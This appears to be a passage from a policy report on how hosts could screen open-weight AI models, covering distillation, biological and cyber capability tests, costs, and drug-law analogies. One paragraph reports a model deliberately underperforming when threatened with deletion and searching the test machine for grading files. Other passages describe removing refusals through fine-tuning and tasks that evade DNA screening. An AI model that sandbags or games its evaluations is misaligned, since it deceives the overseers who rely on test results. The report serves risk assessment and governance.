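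Anthropic's own measures may have made listing seem less urgent, but the figures on their effectiveness come from Anthropic and cover only its own service. CTB with Zhou Zhou report Anthropic's claim that new safeguards cut the amount of reasoning outsiders could extract from Claude by 90–99%. Its system for detecting distillation reportedly has a false-positive rate below 0.1%. David Sacks, an adviser to Donald Trump on AI, suggested that such defences could reduce the need for government intervention. But Anthropic has warned that distillers will move to less protected models, and Reuters' account of Moonshot turning to Google's and Meta's models fits that warning.

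### Theft and hazard are different grounds for a list

The Attackers List is based on how a company got its abilities, but hosts that want to keep hazardous models off their services need to know what a model can do. A company that used fraudulent accounts to distil Claude into a harmless translation model would qualify for the list, while one that used public data to build a model able to help with biological weapons would not. A company that distilled P would not qualify either, because the bill protects only closed models with American owners and P's weights are public.

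The grounds for listing sometimes overlap. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House select committee on China, says an unnamed American developer found that Zhipu's newest open model could build complete cyberattack tools about as well as Anthropic's Mythos Preview. Zhipu is also one of the companies that Anthropic accuses of distillation, and it has been on the Entity List since January 2025. It still published the model's weights, and the committee estimates that someone could strip out the safeguards for a few thousand dollars in computing. The Entity List restricts what American firms may send to Zhipu, but it doesn't stop anyone from downloading what Zhipu publishes.

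A host could adopt a stricter rule and refuse everything from a listed developer. It would lose that developer's harmless models, which might be most of them, and other people could still upload the dangerous one. If the rule covered the developer's models no matter who uploaded them, the host would have to recognise unlabelled copies, which would again require matching files or testing lineage. The House committees point out that a downloaded model can pass into other products under a new name with no sign of its origin. The Treasury and the White House science office have discussed making American companies disclose which Chinese models they use, but companies could not disclose a model's origin if they didn't know it.

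Requiring uploaders to prove their identity would make it harder for a listed company to use an anonymous account. It would also burden the many people who publish harmless models under pseudonyms, and it wouldn't identify the developer when the uploader is a stranger who downloaded the files. A person with no connection to any listed company can fine-tune P or train a student model on its answers, and a host checking uploaders against a list of developers would have no reason to stop either upload.

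## Listing capabilities

A list of capabilities would cover a copy, fine-tune, student or reproduction of P, because all four can give the same harmful help. It would not cover harmless models trained on P's answers.

A model would stay off the list only if it scored below the limit. It could score low because it lacks the ability or because the test failed to bring the ability out, and a host can't easily tell which.

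### The parts of a capability rule

A host would need a definition of the harm, an evaluation that measures whether a model can help with it, a threshold score, someone to run the evaluation, and a policy for untested uploads.

Developers already define harm in ways that could lead them to opposite ratings of the same model. OpenAI rates a model's biology capability "High" if it would give novices meaningful help, beyond what they could get elsewhere, in creating a known biological threat (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025). The American developer Reflection AI rates a model "Limited" if it doesn't materially expand the threat beyond that of comparable open models, which people can already download (*Beam Model Technical Report*, 2026). If several open models could already help a novice make a weapon, a new one with the same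 ability might be High under OpenAI's definition and Limited under Reflection's.

Hosts have no agreed capability threshold to adopt. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a survey of open-weight models and their regulation, found no common standard for deciding when developers should release advanced models openly. METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed OpenAI's tests of its open model gpt-oss-120b and asked for clear criteria for High capability. OpenAI replied that it had set internal thresholds in advance, but didn't share them or its reasoning.

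Developers know their own models best, but they also want to release them. A government laboratory has no product to launch and can test open weights without the developer's help. For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) downloaded the open model from Hugging Face and ran it on its own servers.

CAISI finished that assessment 22 days after Z.ai released the model. At 2,000 downloads a day, the rate in the earlier example of a leak, people would download a dangerous model 44,000 times in that period. A host could prevent this by holding every upload until it had an assessment result, but that would delay every harmless model too.

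A developer can spare hosts that choice by giving testers access before it publishes the weights. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to release the weights by 27 July. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and CAISI published their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July. The model's hosting arrangements limited them to a selection of their cyber tests, so these early results were incomplete.

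### Tests of biological ability

Most biology tests check whether a model knows what a skilled laboratory worker knows. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, developed the four tests in the table. Reflection AI ran them on Beam, its first open-weight model, and on 12 other open models. SecureBio uses the expert reference score to compare models with human biologists, who mostly answered questions matched to their own fields.

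| Test | Subject | Questions | Expert reference | Beam | Best of the 13 models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test (MBCT) | Routine laboratory knowledge | 200 | 33% | 48.5% | 59.3% (Kimi K3) |
| World-Class Biology (WCB) | Interpreting research findings | 96 | 14% | 37.9% | 47.9% (Kimi K3) |
| Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) | Troubleshooting virology experiments | 107 | 21.1% | 52% | 56.4% (GLM-5.2) |
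| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test (HPCT) | Laboratory work with dangerous pathogens | 100 | 31% | 61% | 61% (Beam) |

In WCB the model writes its answers, and a jury of three other models grades them. In the other three tests, the model must select every correct statement from a list and no incorrect ones. A list of four statements has 15 possible selections, so a random guess succeeds about 7% of the time, and a list of ten has 1,023. Scores around 50% are therefore far above chance.

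Closed models score in a similar range. Meta's *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety and Preparedness Report* reports HPCT scores of 63.0% for GPT-5.4 and 64.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, although the questions may have changed between Meta's tests and Reflection's.

Other tests ask a model to carry out a task. In one from SecureBio's ABC-Bench, the model must divide a DNA sequence into shorter pieces that a laboratory could buy and join, and a program checks the design. Beam succeeded in 23 of the 28 attempts it completed and solved all ten sequences at least once. Three other open models never failed. A harder task is to redesign a sequence so that a DNA supplier's safety screening would miss it. Kimi K3 had the highest average score, 46.2%, and Beam scored 27.9%. Each task used only ten sequences, and nobody ordered any DNA or tested the designs in a laboratory.

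A trial with people measures the harm more directly than a quiz does. Reflection recruited 20 people without a science background and gave them five hours to write a plan for reconstructing the 1918 influenza virus. Ten used a pre-release version of Beam and ten used Kimi K3. An expert marked each plan against 14 criteria. The Kimi group averaged 6.6 and the Beam group 0.4, but 17 of the 20 people scored zero, and one Kimi user scored 56, about 85% of that group's total.

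Reflection concluded that neither model gives novices material help. The many zeros support that, but 20 people are too few to rule out a dangerous model that helps one user in ten. Nobody in the trial worked without a model, so the results also can't show how much either model added to what a novice could do alone.

### Tests of cyber ability

A tester can measure cyber ability more directly by letting a model attack a simulated network and recording how far it gets. UK AISI built such a network, called The Last Ones, with about 20 computers and a 32-step route through them that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Each model gets ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens.

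On average, GLM-5.2 reached step 11 of the simulated attack and Kimi K3 reached step 17, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models did so six and seven times. UK AISI and CAISI conclude that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself once someone has given it access. However, the simulation has no defenders and does not penalize models for setting off alarms.

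ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University, tests models on 41 real flaws in the program that runs JavaScript in Chrome. The model tries to build the most powerful attack it can from each flaw, and its score is the share of possible milestones it reaches. Kimi K3 scored 32% but never reached the most serious milestone, running its own code on the target, which the strongest models reached on about 20 flaws. GLM-5.2 scored 24% in this assessment and 21.4% in CAISI's earlier one, so a difference of two or three points is too small for a host to base a decision on.

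Models often take different sets of tests, so CAISI combines the results using item response theory, a method from school examinations. It assumes that a model with ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with probability

p = 1 / ( 1 + e^−(θ − δ) )

and finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results. On CAISI's published scale, 400 extra points multiply the odds of success by ten. If one model has an even chance of solving a task, a model 400 points stronger has odds of ten to one, or about 91%. A host could use such a scale to set one threshold for models that had taken different tests. The estimate is only as good as the data, and CAISI's estimate for Kimi K3 has a wide margin of error because it comes from ExploitBench alone.

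Reflection used 50 private challenges from the security company Irregular, in which the model must break in to find a hidden piece of text. The two best open models solved 31. No model solved more than six of the 14 hard challenges, and only one solved the single expert challenge. A threshold in the middle of this scale would separate the models poorly, because most can do the easy challenges and few can do the hard ones.

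### What a test costs

The computing for a standard cyber test is fairly cheap. One attempt at The Last Ones cost about $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro at the developers' advertised prices, according to UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* Ten attempts would cost about $460 and $12, respectively.

UK AISI also sets 70 shorter tasks, which range in difficulty from those for someone with little security knowledge to those for an expert with over ten years' experience. It allows five attempts at each task and up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt, for a maximum of 875 million tokens. At the same price per token, this would cost about $400 for GLM-5.2, bringing the total to about $860. These prices assume that a company already offers the model as a service. For a new upload, the host would have to rent machines and set up the model itself.

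The human work in testing a model's capabilities costs more than the computing. To create a test called TroubleshootingBench, OpenAI had specialists write up laboratory procedures that they had used themselves and couldn't find online, then hired 12 biologists with doctorates to provide a human score. Reflection's trial took about 100 hours of participants' time, plus the work of the experts who designed the marking scheme and graded the plans. A host could reuse a test on many models, but running a new trial with people for every upload would be impractical.

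### Why a score is a lower bound

A low score shows that a model failed in one particular set-up. Elicitation, the effort a tester makes to bring out a model's full ability, can change the score considerably. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 scored 5–10% lower on mathematics tests without a prompt that Z.ai recommends. Beam averaged 27.9% on the DNA-screening task, but 51.6% when Reflection counted only the best of three attempts at each sequence. UK AISI says it probably underestimated open models slightly because it didn't tune its set-up to them.

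Testers also have to deal with refusals, and CAISI left in place those that developers had trained into the models' weights. People can remove these refusals from an open model, and *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that they can also train it further for harmful uses. For that reason, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls for assessments of the harm an open model could do after malicious fine-tuning.

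OpenAI ran such an assessment before it released gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker who had expert staff and at least a million dollars' worth of computing, but who could not train a comparable model from scratch. They used reinforcement learning to reward the model for complying with harmful requests, which brought its refusal rate close to zero without making it less capable. They then trained one version on biology questions and web browsing, and another on hacking challenges.

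On one set of questions about creating biological threats, the released model scored zero because it always refused, while the version retrained for biology beat the expert score of about 20%. The retrained version still did worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, even after training on that skill. Overall, it performed below OpenAI's closed model o3, which OpenAI had rated below High. According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI's safety advisory group concluded that the retrained versions didn't reach High in biology or cyber.

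The version retrained for hacking barely improved. The original had never refused the hacking tasks, so retraining had no refusals to remove, and most of its failures came from poor planning and misuse of tools. In the simulated networks, every version scored zero without hints. A host couldn't account for retraining by adding the same allowance to every score, because retraining helped a great deal in the other subject and hardly at all in hacking.

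METR found that OpenAI had at least partly addressed all six of METR's most urgent recommendations. But OpenAI's threat model left out some realistic cases, such as a biology start-up that retrains the model heavily for its own research and publishes the new weights. METR did its review under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI approved the text before publication, although METR says its conclusions didn't change. Since OpenAI tested only one model, released more than a year ago, its results don't show how much a stronger 2026 model would gain.

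A host could account for later training by setting a lower limit. In the earlier invented example, hosts refused models that scored 60 or more out of 100 on help with a harmful task. If further training could add 15 points, a model that scores 50 on arrival might reach 65 on somebody's own computer. A limit of 45 would catch it, but the host would also refuse models scoring between 45 and 60 that nobody would retrain for harm.

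A pass would also apply only to the file the tester ran. If someone retrained the model and uploaded the result, the host would need to test the new file.

### Leaked questions and deliberate failure

Developers train models on web text, which can include the questions and answers of public tests. A model that has seen a test scores above its real ability. CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 fit that pattern. On SWE-Bench Verified, a public set of programming problems, GLM-5.2 scored 75.3% and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 87.1%. On CAISI's own private programming test, they scored 41.7% and 60.7%, so the gap was 19 points instead of 12. The two tests measure somewhat different skills, so having seen the public test may explain only part of the difference.

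Leakage of test questions into training data can make a harmless model look dangerous on a dangerous-capability test. Wallace and colleagues included public questions from the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark in their biology training. Scores on those questions would then be weak evidence of how well the model could handle unfamiliar problems. Anyone who trained a model on a broad collection of science questions could cause the same leakage by accident.

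Private tests avoid leakage but are hard to share, because the questions would probably spread if every host received a copy. In biology, the questions and marking schemes can themselves be dangerous, so the company that designed the marking scheme for Reflection's trial left out several key steps. A few trusted testers would have to test models for all hosts, and an uploader whose model failed couldn't inspect the questions to contest the result.

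A model can also fail a test on purpose. Reflection told Beam that it would face deletion if it showed advanced knowledge, then compared its answers with those it gave without the warning. Beam gave measurably more wrong answers after the warning, but GLM-5.3-Flash, another open model, did not. A second model could detect the deception with high accuracy by reading Beam's written reasoning. A host can check an open model in the same way, but this works only if the model writes its intentions down. During the DNA tasks, Beam also searched the test computer for files about grading but found nothing useful.

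### Models that no standard test fits

Some biology models can't answer questions. Evo 2, an open model trained on DNA, works with sequences instead of sentences, so none of SecureBio's four exams would work on it. The open substitutes for AlphaFold 3 predict the shapes of molecules. A host would need a separate test for each kind of model, and somebody would first have to establish which of the model's abilities are dangerous.

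The developers of Evo 2 tried to prevent misuse by leaving dangerous material out of the training data. Princeton CITP's *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models* describes BioRiskEval, a set of tests that researchers at Princeton, Scale, SecureBio and other institutions designed to check whether filtering works. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* reports that fine-tuning quickly restored the missing knowledge in some cases. The researchers also found signs of that knowledge in the unmodified models by training a simple classifier on their activations. Testing such a model only as released could miss an ability that a little further work would bring out.

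### Skills that help both sides

The break-in at Hugging Face showed that attackers and defenders need the same cyber skills. In biology, the laboratory skills that HPCT measures are useful for both developing vaccines and making weapons, so a high score doesn't indicate which purpose a model will be used for.

Models can refuse some harmful requests while still answering legitimate ones. On SecureBio's BioTIER test, Beam refused 64.6% of 398 high-risk requests and answered 97.2% of 144 harmless ones. Most of the other open models refused fewer than 36% of the high-risk requests. In cybersecurity, a harmful request may contain no sign of its purpose. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 refused most requests that were openly malicious but none of ten tasks that asked it to build an exploit for a browser flaw.

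A host's rule couldn't count refusals much in a model's favor, because OpenAI removed nearly all of gpt-oss's refusals in an experiment. The rule would therefore treat a carefully trained model like Beam the same as an equally capable one that answers everything.

Leaving knowledge out of a model is a stronger safeguard, because users then have to supply it. The 2026 Singapore Consensus cites 2025 research in which filtering out text about biological hazards made a model more than ten times as resistant to learning the subject later as safeguards added after training. Milder filtering may do little. OpenAI roughly halved some of the biology data it used for gpt-oss, and the model still did about as well on biology tests as a similar model trained on the full amount. If a developer's filtering works, the model should also score low after malicious fine-tuning, so the host wouldn't need a special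 exemption for filtered models.

### Screening a million uploads

Testing every upload thoroughly would be expensive, so a host would probably start with the largest models, which tend to be the most capable.

A hub receives one million uploads in a year, and 1% of them, or 10,000, are above a size cutoff. Testing each at $500 costs

1,000,000 × 1% × $500 = $5 million

At $500 per model, testing 10,000 models would cost $5 million and testing all one million would cost $500 million. UK AISI's cyber tests on GLM-5.2 cost more, roughly $860, but $500 would be plenty for a smaller model. The $500 doesn't include malicious fine-tuning. If that cost $1 million per model, $5 million would pay for five models instead of 10,000.

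A size cutoff relies on small models being weak, but distillation can make small models capable. Meta released Muse Glimmer in August 2026 with 30 billion weights, a seventeenth as many as Beam. The *Muse Glimmer Model Card* (2026) reports that Meta distilled it from the larger Muse Spark for use on consumer hardware. In Reflection's tests, Muse Glimmer and the 12 other open models all scored at least 48.3% on HPCT, compared with the expert reference of 31%. A host that tested only models above 100 billion weights would not have tested Muse Glimmer.

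If the 990,000 uploads below the cutoff included 20 student models able to give serious help with a weapon, the host would miss all of them, and they would be the easiest dangerous models to run at home. Lowering the cutoff to cover 10% of uploads would cost $50 million, and some of the 20 might still be smaller than the new cutoff.

The host could instead give every upload a short quiz and keep the full test for those that do well. At $2 each, quizzing a million uploads would cost $2 million. If 2% of them went on to the full test, that would add $10 million, for a total of $12 million. The quiz would have to be hard enough that ordinary models fail it, and writing one becomes more difficult every year.

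### Thresholds that cover more models each year

A fixed threshold covers few models when testers set it and many a few years later. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* reports that models first matched the institute's expert score on open-ended chemistry and biology questions in 2024, and that the best now exceed it by up to 60%. If hosts refused every model that beat experts on HPCT, they would have to refuse all 13 models in Reflection's comparison, including gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI released after finding that the model was below OpenAI's High level.

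Cyber tests have changed in the same way. Only a few closed models used to be able to complete The Last Ones, but the open model Kimi K3 has now completed it too. Because open models are only months behind closed ones, a threshold set at the level of today's best closed model might cover several popular open models within a year. The host would then have to remove models that many businesses already use, and removing them would achieve less because copies of equally capable models would be widely available.

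A host could avoid this by judging each upload against models that are already public, as Reflection does. That keeps the list short, but the standard can drift. In a hypothetical example, evaluators consider a score of 60 dangerous, the best open model scores 40, and hosts accept any model that scores no more than five points above the best one available at the time. If each new release gains four points, the fifth reaches 60 without any host breaking the rule. Wallace and colleagues warn of the same drift and recommend that developers consider a model's absolute risk as well as the risk it adds.

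The fixed threshold could also rise when society becomes better protected, for example after DNA suppliers improve their screening. It would then reflect how much damage a capable user could still do, rather than how common the ability had become. Hosts aren't well placed to judge that damage, so a government or a panel of biologists and security experts would probably have to.

### Drugs and pathogens

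Drug laws have faced a similar choice. When a law lists drugs by name, a chemist can alter a molecule slightly and sell something the list doesn't cover, much as a small change to a model's file gives it a new hash.

The United States bans variants of fentanyl as a chemical family. The Drug Enforcement Administration imposed a temporary ban in 2018, and the HALT Fentanyl Act made it permanent in July 2025. The Act defines the family by five kinds of change to fentanyl's structure, so a laboratory can classify a sample without measuring its effects. In a 2021 review, *Synthetic Opioids*, the Government Accountability Office found that law enforcement encounters with these substances fell by nearly 90% between 2016–17 and 2018–19. China's 2019 ban on the family may have contributed.

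The family ban has the same weaknesses as a list of lineages. It can cover harmless substances, because a similar structure doesn't guarantee a similar effect, and it misses unrelated drugs that act the same way. Nitazenes, some of which are stronger than fentanyl, belong to a different chemical family, so the fentanyl law doesn't cover them.

The UK's Psychoactive Substances Act 2016 bans the supply of substances based on their effect, covering any that alter a person's mental functioning or emotional state by stimulating or depressing the central nervous system. Parliament had to exempt alcohol, nicotine, caffeine and medicines, which also fit that description. Prosecutors need evidence of the effect and have relied on laboratory tests of how a substance acts on receptors. These tests are a proxy for its effect on a person, much as an AI benchmark is a proxy for real harm. The Home Office's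 2018 review found that shops had largely stopped selling these substances openly, but street dealers had taken over some of the trade.

American rules on dangerous pathogens list organisms by name. Once companies could make long stretches of DNA to order, the government asked the National Academies whether it could define these pathogens by genetic sequence instead. *Sequence-Based Classification of Select Agents* (2010) concluded that scientists couldn't reliably predict from a sequence alone whether an organism would be dangerous. It suggested using sequences to decide whether an organism belongs to a known dangerous group, which is closer to checking an AI model's provenance than to evaluating its capabilities.

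Testing what a model can do is easier than testing a pathogen, because evaluators can run the model on an isolated computer, while confirming that a newly designed virus is dangerous would mean making it. But models are harder to regulate than drugs, because anyone with a model's weights can retrain it after testing, whereas a drug's chemistry stays the same. Dealers also have to make and transport every dose, which gives the police repeated chances to seize it, while one person who downloads a model can copy it at almost no cost.
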